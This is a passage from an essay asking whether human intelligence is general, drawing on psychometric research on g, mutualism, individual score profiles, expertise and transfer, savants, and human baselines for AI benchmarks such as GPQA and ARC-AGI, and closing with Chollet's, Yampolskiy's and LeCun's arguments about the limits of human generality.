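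Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they argue that different tests use some of the same processes, but they add that some processes are used far more often than others. Verbal tests use verbal processes and spatial tests use spatial ones, while nearly all difficult tests require people to keep a goal in mind and ignore distractions. A weakness in these shared processes is a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the steps in a puzzle will fail it however well they can picture the pieces. Kovacs and Conway therefore use a noncompensatory model, like the one for the mathematics problem in French. In their view, g summarizes overlapping processes and causes nothing itself. The theory still leaves room for a moderate kind of generality, because people would have several capacities that serve a wide range of tasks.

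Van der Maas and colleagues explain the correlations through mutualism, in which abilities help one another develop. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier for a child to develop good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. The researchers compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with better water also had more plants and fish, a biologist would not need to look for a single "lake factor", because water quality, plants and fish can all support one another.

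They borrow a standard model of how populations of species grow:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of a mental process, aᵢ sets its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. The weight Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from process j. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each process therefore ends at its own limit plus whatever help it gets from the others.

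The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. A person with a high limit for one process was no more likely to have a high limit for another. When the processes did not help each other, the correlations were close to zero. When each process helped every other with a weight of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well, although the simulation contained no g. The result held when some weights were negative, as they might be if practising one skill left less time for another.

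In this model, people can reach the same overall level for different reasons. One person may owe it to a high limit in memory, another to a high limit in language, and a third to having no low limits. This resembles the offsetting in the student's marks, except that a strength raises the weaker abilities during development rather than only compensating for them in the total. Mutualism can also produce something like Gardner's separate intelligences. When the simulation had strong links within four groups of processes and weak links between the groups, it yielded four group factors and a general one. As the links between groups weaken towards zero, the general factor disappears.

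Correlations from a single round of testing cannot settle which explanation is correct. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that their simplest model and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply identical correlations. Evidence about development is more useful. Test scores in the first three years of life barely correlate with scores at 18, whereas scores at 11 correlate strongly. Mutualism predicts this, because starting levels in the model don't affect where growth ends. But tests for infants may measure different things, such as coordination, in which case a common cause could be present all along.

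### Can differences between people describe one mind?

Even if one of these explanations were established, the correlations would show how people differ, not how much each person can do. Raising or lowering everyone's French score by 40 marks changes no correlation, because the calculation first subtracts each test's average from its scores. This removes any information the average held about how able people are.

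If everyone in a population were equally and extremely good at mathematics, languages, music and surgery, their scores would differ only by chance error. There would be no positive manifold and no g, even though each person would have a very broad range of abilities. By contrast, if a hundred pocket calculators had processors of different speeds, their times on addition, division and square roots would correlate almost perfectly. This would give a very strong g, even though the calculators can only do arithmetic. Adding a French test would not reveal this limit to someone who looked only at correlations, because every calculator would score zero, and a test on which all scores are the same cannot correlate with anything.

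The mutualism model also shows that correlations between abilities don't indicate how high those abilities are. If the average limit is 3 and all the weights are 0.05, the 16 processes reach an average level of 12. In another of the simulations, the processes gave each other no help but their limits correlated at 0.5. The correlations between abilities were again about 0.5, but with an average limit of 3, the abilities would reach an average of only 3. If the processes helped each other with weights of 0.05 but everybody had identical limits of 3, each process would reach 12 in every person and there would be no correlations.

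Researchers infer latent variables, such as g, from scores without observing them. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden allowed that differences in such a variable may cause differences in scores between people, but denied that the standard models describe causes within an individual. To support a claim about one person's mind, researchers would have to model the processes at work in that person.

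Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each subject. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits the objection with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. If Weinberger is right, the claim that g causes scores needs evidence about individuals, which a table of correlations between people does not contain.

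Peter Molenaar argued more broadly in 2004 for studying individuals in their own right. Patterns across people match patterns within a person only under strict conditions, which he took from the mathematical theory of ergodicity. Everyone's abilities must vary together in the same way, and the pattern must remain stable over time. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes emotion data in which the two patterns were opposite for some people. People who felt more fear also avoided more, but some individuals avoided less when they felt more afraid.

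Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested this for mental abilities. They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 perform nine tasks of memory and mental speed on about 100 days over six months. They could then calculate correlations across people, as Spearman had done, and also across each person's days. They scored how evenly the main factor involved all nine tasks, with a maximum score of 3. The average score was 2.93 across people and 2.08 within a person. The within-person average fell to 1.06 once they removed longer-term trends such as improvement with practice.

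The patterns within people also varied between participants. Once those trends were removed, the correlations between people predicted someone's good and bad days on almost every task no better than guessing that the person would perform at their own average.

This is strong evidence against using g to describe what goes on inside an individual. But it doesn't show that individuals are narrow, because the experiment measured daily fluctuations. A person's memory and speed could rise and fall independently from day to day while both remained excellent.

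### Does the predictive power of g answer the objection?

Defenders of g can reply that it predicts too much to be a quirk of the tests. *Intelligence and School Grades* (Roth, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 240 samples with over 100,000 pupils and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades, after correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of pupils in some samples. *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found that the general factor in their test scores at 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in their exam results at 16.

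The figures for work are lower and more disputed. For many years psychologists quoted a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to 0.31. The dispute is mainly about a statistical correction. When a firm hires only high scorers, its staff differ less in ability than its applicants did, which lowers the correlation among the staff, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and his colleagues argued that many of the studies had tested existing staff who had not been selected by that test, so there was little basis for a large adjustment. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that leaving out the adjustment makes the estimate too low. A later analysis by Sackett's group, which used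 only studies from this century, found a correlation of just over 0.2.

Differences in general ability account for about a quarter of the variation in job performance on the old estimate, and about a twentieth on the newest. Even the lowest estimate covers many kinds of work, which would be surprising if the abilities behind them had nothing in common. The school results are even stronger evidence, and count heavily against an extreme version of the specialist reading, in which the mind is a set of unconnected talents.

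However, these correlations are not evidence for a common cause over its rivals. A score that reflected the total of Thomson's bonds would also predict exam results, since exams would draw on many of the same bonds. The correlations also don't measure the breadth of a child's abilities, since a correlation of 0.81 only helps predict which children will do better than others.

The predictive evidence may be more relevant to whether a person could learn any of many things than to whether each person already does many things well. If much the same pupils learn French, chemistry and geography fastest, then learning those subjects probably draws on something in common, and slower pupils presumably have some of it too. But differences in speed do not show how much anyone can eventually learn. The slowest pupil might master all three subjects with enough time, or even the fastest might never master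 any.

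## How broad are individual people, and what do their peaks show?

Correlations describe groups, so measuring a person's breadth requires looking at their individual profile. Neuropsychologists, who test people for signs of brain damage, have collected many profiles to learn how uneven a healthy person's scores can be. In 2003 David Schretlen and colleagues reported on 197 healthy adults, each with 32 scores from 15 tests. They converted every score to standard deviations from the average and measured the gap between each person's best and worst. The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations. For two thirds of the people, the gap exceeded 3 standard deviations, equivalent to 45 points on an IQ scale.

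Gaps of that size are unusual between the five index scores of an IQ test. They are common here mainly because there are so many scores. Someone who rolls a die 32 times will almost certainly see both a one and a six, while someone who rolls it twice seldom will. If every pair of tests correlates at r and scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is

gap = d × √(1 − r)

where d is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of the same number of unrelated scores. It is about 2.5 for six tests and 4.1 for 32. Whatever the tests have in common raises or lowers all of a person's scores together, so it adds nothing to the gap.

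| Number of tests | Expected gap if tests correlate at 0.3 | Expected gap from measurement error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The last column describes someone whose true standing is the same on every test, when each test has a reliability of 0.8. On 32 tests, this person would still appear to have a gap of almost two standard deviations.

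The middle column matches the results from a much shorter battery quite well. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* used only six tasks, all measuring executive functions such as planning and self-control. The gap exceeded one standard deviation in 96% of participants and two in 52%.

Measurement error probably explains only a minority of the unevenness that Schretlen and colleagues found. Under the table's assumptions, removing the error would shrink the expected gap on 32 tests from 3.5 to 2.9. When Schretlen's team dropped each person's best and worst scores, the ones most likely to be flukes, 27% of people still had a gap above 3. But many tests are less reliable than 0.8. According to the University of Virginia's *Cognitive Scores Vary as Much within Test Takers as Between Age Groups*, the psychologist Timothy Salthouse gave people 16 tests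 three times over two weeks and found that a person's scores on the same test varied about as much as the scores of different age groups. A profile from one sitting therefore reflects temporary ups and downs as well as lasting strengths and weaknesses.

Low scores are also common in healthy people. The 2004 norms for one large battery included 1,189 neurologically normal adults who took at least 25 tests. Even after scores were adjusted for age, sex, race and education, 87% of them had at least one score more than one standard deviation below average, and 28% had at least one more than two standard deviations below.

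If the mind consisted of separate talents, one might expect some people's scores to be lopsided, with a long tail of failures. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* examined how 30 scores were distributed for each of 327 healthy adults. Nobody's scores were abnormally lopsided, and only 3% to 5% of people had markedly more extreme scores than a bell curve would produce. Most profiles therefore look like ordinary scatter around a person's own average. However, tests like these mostly measure things that nearly every adult can do to some extent, such as remembering a list of words, so they are unlikely to reveal an ability that someone lacks entirely.

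All of these results compare people with one another. David Wechsler, who created the IQ tests that carry his name, argued in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) that the differences are modest in absolute terms. He set aside the most extreme cases and looked at abilities with a true zero, such as how many digits someone can repeat. The best scores were rarely more than about three times the worst. If he was right, even a person's worst basic ability is usually still usable. This doesn't extend to things that people must learn from others, since an adult who has never studied French or chess may know nothing about either.

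### Does unevenness grow with ability?

Spearman suggested in 1927 that g matters more among less able people, an idea psychologists call his law of diminishing returns. If it holds, the most able people would have the most uneven profiles, relative to others like them, and would look the most like specialists.

Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. They found that tests do correlate less in more able groups, and that the effect had barely changed over that time. The effect seems small, though. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes an analysis of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, split into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. The first principal component of seven other tests accounted for 36.2% of the variation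 among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. If all the tests in a group correlated equally, these shares would correspond to correlations of 0.26 and 0.34. The expected gap between a pupil's best and worst results would then be only slightly wider among the high scorers, at 2.3 of their own group's standard deviations, compared with 2.2 among the low scorers.

Some of the effect may come from the tests themselves. If a test has too few hard questions, able pupils bunch together at the top, which weakens its correlations with other tests. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, reshaped the scores of British twins into a normal distribution before comparing the abler half with the less able half. Correlations were still weaker in the abler half at ages 7, 9 and 10, as Spearman predicted, but the difference was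 significant only at age 7, and there mainly among girls.

Unevenness may depend more on schooling. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) used data on 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between rules). In 26 of 34 estimates, general ability made less difference to scores among children who had more of it, as Spearman's law predicts.

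Bardach and colleagues also separated a general factor from a specific factor for each subject. When children started kindergarten, the specific factors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in mathematics and in working memory. By fourth grade, their share had risen to 17% in mathematics and 29% in working memory. The role of the general factor showed no consistent trend. The researchers take this as support for psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory, in which children invest a general ability in particular subjects according to their interests and opportunities.

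That interpretation is reasonable for mathematics and reading. It fits working memory less well, because the specific factor for working memory grew the most even though schools do not teach children to repeat digits backwards. The children took much the same digit test each time, so this factor could partly reflect strategies for that test. The specific loadings also tended to be smaller when the model allowed each year's score to depend directly on the previous year's.

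In the same data, a specific strength usually helped children with low general ability more than it helped those with high general ability. This was true in all the estimates for reading and science, and in mathematics from third grade onward. A child with weak general ability can therefore partly make up for it in a single subject by knowing that subject well.

### What does a tilt towards one subject predict?

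The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. It selected children who, before they were 13, scored in the top 1% for their age on the SAT, a college admissions test. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) examined what 2,409 of them had achieved about 25 years later.

Park calculated each child's ability level (the mathematics score plus the verbal score) and ability tilt (the mathematics score minus the verbal score). As *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* points out, someone with 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal has the same tilt as someone with 500 and 300, despite having a much higher level. In Park's sample, level and tilt correlated at only 0.02, so a child's level was almost no help in predicting tilt.

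| Later achievement | Average mathematics score | Average verbal score | Level | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | 626 | 471 | 1097 | 155 |
| Literary publication | 561 | 567 | 1128 | −6 |
| PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 642 | 499 | 1141 | 143 |
| PhD in the humanities | 553 | 572 | 1125 | −19 |

The inventors and the writers did not differ significantly in level, but their tilts differed by 1.67 standard deviations. If tilt follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen inventor would lean further towards mathematics than a randomly chosen writer about 88% of the time. This is an impressive prediction of what people would be doing in their thirties from a three-hour test taken at age 12.

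These people could do more than one kind of work. The writers had almost equal scores in the two subjects, and stood out mainly because they lacked the inventors' tilt toward mathematics. Their average of 561 in mathematics was close to the 575 of participants whose highest degree was a bachelor's or master's in a technical field, so many of them could presumably have become engineers. The inventors were not weak in language either. Park notes that children like these score similarly to ordinary college-bound pupils about five years older.

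Interest may explain part of the link between tilt and career. *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* reports that combinations of abilities and preferences at 13 distinguished different kinds of eminent career 35 years later. A child who finds mathematics slightly easier than writing may enjoy it more, practise it more and choose it at college, which could turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in skill. Park's findings also cover only the top 1%, and it is unclear how well they apply to children who find both subjects hard.

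### Can someone have a peak without breadth?

Savants are people with one skill far above the rest of their abilities. Many are autistic or have an intellectual disability, and the skill is often music, drawing, mental arithmetic or naming the weekday for any date. *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), by the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli, describes Christopher, a man who could read, write or speak more than 15 languages but could not look after himself. His nonverbal IQ ranged from 42 to 76 on different tests. He made rapid progress when the researchers taught him Berber, a North African language, but had trouble with parts of an invented language that followed rules found in no human language. His gift seems to have been for human languages rather than for rule systems in general.

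Cases like Christopher's show that an extraordinary peak does not by itself establish general intelligence. They are less of a problem for the argument from test scores, which relies on a good total. A savant who scored 100 in one paper and 15 in each of the other four would average 32, below the pass mark of most exams. He could pass only if the school gave his best subject more weight than the others.

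Savants are also not a good model for people in general. Their profiles attract attention because they are rare, and even a savant usually has some ability outside the peak. In a 2009 study, Patricia Howlin and colleagues found that 39 of 137 autistic people had a savant skill or an exceptional cognitive ability. None of the savants had a nonverbal IQ below 50. Christopher's lowest result was below 50, so 50 cannot be a strict minimum, but Howlin's finding suggests that most savant skills need some support from other abilities. Christopher could also hold a conversation and recognise the people he knew, which Deep Blue could not do.

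### How far does expertise transfer?

Most experts are neither savants nor geniuses, and their peaks come from years of practice. In a 1973 study of chess skill, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after one look, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

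If the master had just had a better memory, he would have remembered more of the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that he had learned to recognise thousands of groups of pieces and could remember each group as one item. Simon and Fernand Gobet later pooled similar experiments and found that masters have a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups occur there by chance. Their advantage on real positions is far larger.

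Chase found an even narrower skill in research with Anders Ericsson. A student known as SF practised repeating strings of digits for about 230 hours over a year and a half. His limit rose from 7 digits to 79. SF, a keen runner, remembered many of the digits by turning them into running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

A high chess rating is weak evidence of high ability elsewhere. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined the available evidence in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive abilities, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in skill. For reasoning with new material, the correlation was 0.32 in young players and 0.11 in adults. The adult figure may underestimate the role of ability, because people who find chess hard are likely to quit before anyone tests them.

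Learning chess also does little to raise other abilities. Giovanni Sala and Gobet reported in 2016 that children who received chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation in academic and cognitive skills compared with other children. But few of the experiments gave the comparison group a new activity, so the gain could have come from the excitement of doing something different. When Sala and Gobet reviewed training in chess, music and working memory the next year, they found that effects on skills unlike those trained shrank towards zero in better-designed experiments. They found the same pattern in a later analysis of 54 studies of music lessons, which covered almost 7,000 children.

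These results are strong evidence against the idea that a peak in one area raises the rest of a person's profile. They are much weaker evidence against general intelligence, because a general ability to learn does not require each thing learned to help with everything else. Someone could learn chess and then French without either helping the other. The patterns learned in chess would apply only to chess, but whatever let the person learn them might be useful in many subjects.

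Research on education suggests that broad training can have broad effects. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets with over 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Because school covers many subjects, this gain could occur even if learning any one subject does little to improve other skills. Researchers still disagree about whether schooling improves a general ability or only specific skills that IQ tests include.

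### Too little ability or too little time?

The student's 36 in French could reflect either limited ability or limited time, and the same is true of every area in which an expert is ordinary. Chess provides unusually good data because players have ratings and can estimate how long they have practised. Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed 104 Argentinian players in 2007. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours on average, but one needed about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. Some players had practised for over 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

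Practice time matters, since nobody became a master in a few hundred hours. But if time were the only limit, the players should have needed similar amounts of it. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues estimated in 2014 that differences in deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance at games and 21% in music. The rest includes ability, but also measurement error, teaching and starting age, so it is not a direct measure of talent.

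Even if ability set no limit, people would have time to reach the highest level in only a few skills. At four hours a day, 11,000 hours of training takes about seven and a half years. Someone who kept that pace for 45 years could master six skills as demanding as chess, if none of them faded. The US government's classification of jobs lists 867 detailed occupations, so failing to excel in most of them is not evidence that a person has a narrow capacity to learn.

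People have time to learn many more skills if they aim for a level below mastery. The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows about 750 class hours for an English speaker to reach a professional level in French. At 750 hours per skill, a person could learn about 88 skills in the same 45 years. People can therefore become useful at many skills but master only a few. The student's marks show the same pattern on a small scale.

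Showing that someone lacks an ability requires evidence that they haven't developed it despite ordinary experience and teaching. Such evidence exists for some conditions, such as congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty with pitch that affects between about 1% and 4% of people and can leave them unable to recognise a familiar tune without its words. They have usually heard as much music as anyone else, and their intelligence is otherwise normal. Dyslexia is a more common example, though usually a less complete one. Requiring a general intelligence to have no serious gaps would therefore exclude some people whom nearly everyone would call generally intelligent.

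### Whose score is the human baseline?

Because learning takes time, people specialize, and together they reach a high level in far more fields than any of them could alone. This affects human baselines, the human results with which researchers compare a machine's score. A baseline may come from one person, an average or a pool of specialists.

GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, has difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered about 65% correctly. Highly educated people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

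The 65% figure is the combined score of a pool of experts, each tested in their own field. Suppose a biologist, a physicist and a chemist each score 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each field, each would score about 44% alone, but together they would score 65% if each answered only the questions in their own field. A machine that scored 50% on the whole test would do worse than the pool but better than any one of the three experts.

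GPQA scores also make people look narrower than they are. The test's creators paid question writers extra for questions that outsiders could not answer even by searching the web. For the most widely used subset, Diamond, they kept questions that experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so the gap between experts and outsiders on that subset is partly a result of how the questions were selected. A chemist might do far better on an ordinary first-year physics exam than on GPQA's physics questions.

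ARC-AGI-2 is meant to need almost no specialist knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the tasks on more than 400 members of the public. For each task it kept, at least two people found the solution within two attempts, but the average test-taker scored 60%.

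Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows that at least some people can solve each task, which was guaranteed because the foundation left out tasks that fewer than two people had solved. The second shows how much of the test an ordinary person can do. A group can solve nearly all of a test even when its members individually fail four tasks in ten. If ten people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.8%. If each has only a 30% chance, it is still 85%.

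The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games without instructions. The foundation says that humans solve 100% of the games, which it calls environments. This figure also describes the games. It means that every game had some people who completed it, not that the average person completes them all. If someone had an 80% chance of completing each game, independently of the others, their chance of completing 20 in a row would be about 1%.

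ARC-AGI-3 also takes into account how many actions a player needs. Under the scoring rules at its launch, the human standard for each game came from the second-most efficient first-time player. That player may differ from game to game, so it's possible that no individual achieved a perfect human score. The standard is useful for testing whether a machine learns new games as efficiently as skilled people do, but it can overstate one person's breadth because it may combine the results of different people.

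### From what people have learned to what they could learn

A peak shows that a person could learn at least one difficult thing. Chess, surgery and quantum physics are too recent for people to have evolved separate abilities for them, so each expert must have adapted abilities that also serve other purposes. When millions of people do this in thousands of fields, the simplest explanation is that human learning is flexible. This is a conclusion about people in general, and it extends to each individual only if experts in different fields are similar enough that they could have mastered each other's fields.

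The Hungarian teacher László Polgár believed that early and intensive teaching could make any healthy child outstanding in almost any field, and he and his wife Klára tried to show this with their three daughters. He considered mathematics before the family settled on chess, which the eldest daughter, Susan, had taken up after finding a set at home. Susan and Judit became grandmasters, and Judit reached eighth place in the world. Sofia became an international master, one rank below grandmaster.

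Their success is hard to explain as luck in finding three separate chess talents in one family. But the sisters shared genes as well as a method, and Susan had liked chess from the start. Nobody knows how well they would have done in mathematics, or how many other families tried something similar and failed. The gap between Judit and Sofia also suggests that people with very similar training can reach different levels.

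A better test would assign people to fields at random and give them years of good teaching. Diplomats come closer to this than most professionals, because they often have to learn whichever language their next post requires. Many reach a working level in languages as different as Spanish and Korean. But diplomats are educated and carefully selected, and a second language is in some ways an easy case, because everyone who learns one has already learned a first.

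## Are people general beyond the tasks that human tests contain?

French, chess and repeating digits have little in common except that people can learn all of them. People can learn almost everything else in human tests too, because test makers leave out tasks that nobody can do. Including such tasks would be pointless, as Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, because a question that everyone gets wrong doesn't separate strong candidates from weak ones. Psychologists also check their tests against things people value, such as success at school. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) contains a similar complaint, that some IQ questions resemble problems adults often face in daily life and are therefore good at.

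Suppose the school added a sixth paper on working out passwords from the sound of someone typing them, which some computer programs can do. If every student scored zero, the hypothetical student's average would fall from 70 to about 58. With five such papers it would fall to 35, although her ability and class rank would not change. The classmate who scored 70 in every original paper would now have a very uneven profile. A perfectly even profile therefore shows breadth only across the tasks the examiner chose.

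As with ARC-AGI-2, this selection guarantees that some people can do each task, but not that any one person can do many of them. Most people can do at least some of every part of an ordinary IQ test, so their scores are still evidence that individuals can do a wide range of those human tasks.

### General in a limited sense

François Chollet, an AI researcher, compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups, so a varied set of sports tests would produce a physical version of g. This factor would not mean that a fit person could handle any physical task, since human bodies cannot survive on Venus or in most of the ocean. Yet bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also climb Everest and play basketball.

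Chollet thinks evolution favoured adaptability, so people can learn the piano and linear algebra, which their distant ancestors never needed. He calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" because most conceivable tasks lie outside its range. He sees generality as a spectrum that depends on how wide a range of tasks one considers, how efficiently someone turns experience into new skills, and how much the new tasks differ from familiar ones.

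His best example is drawing a route through a small number of points on a page. People can quickly find a route close to the shortest possible, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Only the goal has changed, so unfamiliar materials are unlikely to explain the difference. A likely explanation is that people evolved to find their way around and had no reason to look for the longest route.

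Chollet also mentions multiplying ten-digit numbers, solving spatial puzzles in four dimensions and planning more than a few years ahead. Some of these tasks are limited by what people can do in their heads. With pencil and paper, multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some adding, which is tedious but uses only what children learn at school. The mathematician Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 how to pack spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions, although presumably nobody can picture eight-dimensional space. People can sometimes get round an innate limit by turning the problem into one they can handle, so it is hard to say which problems are beyond them.

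### Are there tasks that no human could learn?

In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) tries to prove that humans are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Under this definition, a single task that a machine can learn and no human can would prove his claim. His candidates include estimating a speaker's face from their voice, using a lightbulb as a microphone, and telling whether someone smokes from a photograph of their retina.

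The conclusion follows if the examples are right, but only because the definition is so demanding. Under it, people would not be general if even one animal species could learn one thing that people could not. Yampolskiy accepts that humans, dolphins and mice are each general within a limited set of domains, which is close to Chollet's position. The two differ mainly over whether limited generality should count as general intelligence.

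It is also uncertain whether people could ever learn these skills. Yampolskiy offers no experiment in which people tried and failed. He suggests estimating how fast people learn to show that even 120 years would be too short. At ten seconds per example and 16 hours a day, someone could study about 250 million examples in 120 years, so they could not learn a task that required a billion.

But this calculation would be misleading if it assumed that people need as many examples as machines do. Chollet noted in 2019 that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep learning system to learn to drive. Currin quotes LeCun as saying that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice (*Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, 2024). The teenager also has 17 years of experience seeing and moving, but the gap is so large that a machine's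 need for data is a poor guide to a person's.

### What if someone scrambled the optic nerve?

LeCun gave a more precise example in a 2019 interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He imagines cutting them in infancy and inserting a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. Every signal would still arrive, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would end up far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to cells nearby. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He concludes that the brain's wiring is specialised for a world in which nearby things belong together.

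The scrambled signals would still contain enough information to undo the scrambling. Neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so a learner could work out which fibres come from neighbouring points by noticing which ones tend to carry similar signals. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues showed that a program could recover the rough positions of about a thousand shuffled pixels from only about a thousand images. If LeCun is right about the child, a fairly simple program can solve a problem that the visual cortex cannot.

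Nobody has run LeCun's experiment, but researchers have rerouted the optic nerves of newborn animals to parts of the brain that normally process sound. Rewired hamsters told visual patterns apart as well as normal hamsters did, according to *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys*. Rewired ferrets also responded to light as something they saw, but *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that their vision was worse than normal. Neither result tests LeCun's prediction directly, because the rerouted signals were not scrambled. Anna Roe and colleagues found in 1990 that the ferrets' auditory cortex contained an orderly map of what they saw, so neighbouring points largely stayed next to each other.

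The same is true of the best-known experiments on altered human vision. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and within about a week he could move around fairly well. Some devices for blind people turn a camera's picture into a pattern of touch on the skin or tongue. *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently of visual pathway* reports that people can use such a device successfully whatever the condition of their visual pathway. *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind* explains that replacing one sense with another requires training. But turning an image over or converting it to touch keeps its parts in order.

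Retinal implants may come slightly closer to scrambling, because they can also stimulate nerve fibres that pass beneath them, which may smear the image. *Visual BOLD Response in Late Blind Subjects with Argus II Retinal Prosthesis* describes adults who received an implant after losing their sight. With long training, their brains responded more strongly to the signals, and they could detect striped patterns they had never seen before. They got no better at judging which way something was moving. This fits LeCun's view that disorderly input is hard to learn from, but the implants were very coarse, and an infant might adapt better than these adults did.

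How far the brain can reassign its parts is also in doubt. When blind people hear sounds made by different objects, activity in an area usually associated with vision can differ with the kind of object. But *Against cortical reorganisation* points out that this also happens to some extent in sighted people. Blindness may therefore strengthen an existing ability rather than create a new one.

LeCun's prediction seems plausible, but it is only about vision. A child with a scrambled optic nerve might see very badly and still learn languages, mathematics and law, as people who have been blind from birth do. Specialised parts, such as the visual system, can contribute to a mind that is general as a whole.

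LeCun also offers a counting argument. Suppose each fibre in the optic nerve is either on or off, and the brain had to learn a yes-or-no answer to every pattern of fibres. Three fibres have 2³, or 8, patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to assign the answers. A million fibres have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and the number of ways to assign the answers is 2 raised to that number. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these assignments, which he takes as a sign that people are "ridiculously specialized".

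However, the same is true of anything that could exist. A device that stores N bits can be in at most 2ᴺ states, so it would need at least one bit for every pattern to be able to learn any possible set of answers. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, far fewer than the number of patterns. Similarly, Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, that people are far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict it either. Such arguments cannot show that people are narrower than some other possible mind.

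### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues use an example much closer to ordinary life: Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires*, LeCun said on another podcast that people are limited at chess because they don't have enough memory to search the huge tree of possible moves.

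A chess rating, like an IQ, compares people with one another, but comparing Carlsen with computers is also relative. Deep Blue played extremely well by the standards of 1997, and modern programs would beat it easily even though it has not got any worse. If losing to a stronger player makes someone bad at chess, any player could become bad just because someone wrote a better program.

The Carlsen example also concerns how well people do at their best tasks, not how wide a range of tasks they can do well. Skill at their best tasks still matters to Goldfeder and colleagues because they think people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to deal with. Chess looks like an obvious exception, as do Chollet's examples of the piano and linear algebra. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are not really good at chess, so their case depends heavily on judging Carlsen by a computer's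 standard.

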